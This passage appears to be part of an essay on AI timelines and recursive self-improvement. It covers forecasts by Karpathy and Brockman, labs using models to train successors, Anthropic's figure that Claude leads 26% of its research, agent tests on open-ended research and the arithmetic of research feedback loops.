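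Karpathy estimated in October 2025 that making AI agents as dependable as an employee would take about a decade. He based this on intuition from about 15 years in the field, and a year of rapid progress does not refute it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in 2026 that the company was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and would have it within a couple of years, a forecast that will be much easier to check than Karpathy's.

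### Language models that help to build language models

Laboratories use their current models to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next ones, which is a form of the seed idea that Yudkowsky did not describe. Ren and colleagues divide self-improvement into changes to the scaffold around a model, which are quick and easy to reverse, and changes to its weights, which are slower but last longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only its scaffold. A laboratory whose model helps to train a successor is making the second kind of change, although people still decide what to build and whether to release it.

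Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks limits what this increase implies about the speed of research. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would speed up by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work it does not lead.

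Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, independently tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that judgment about research is harder to automate than programming. Eurisko had a similar weakness, since Lenat had to discard its unproductive rules himself.

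Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Whether a loop sustains itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose a gain of 10 points helps researchers find another 8, and each later gain is also 80% of the one before. The gains shrink to 6.4, then 5.1, and add up to 50 points. If each gain were 120% of the one before, the gains would keep growing until something else stopped them. Pope expects a sharp rise around when AI systems begin to contribute more to research than people do.

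LLMs might reach that point without solving Byrnes's problem. One commenter on his post argued that AI research needs few new concepts, because statistics, reinforcement learning and other relevant fields are already well developed and models learn them in pretraining. Patel expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn from experience, as Sutton wants. An LLM would then be the seed for a different kind of system, though one that began with much of what people had written.
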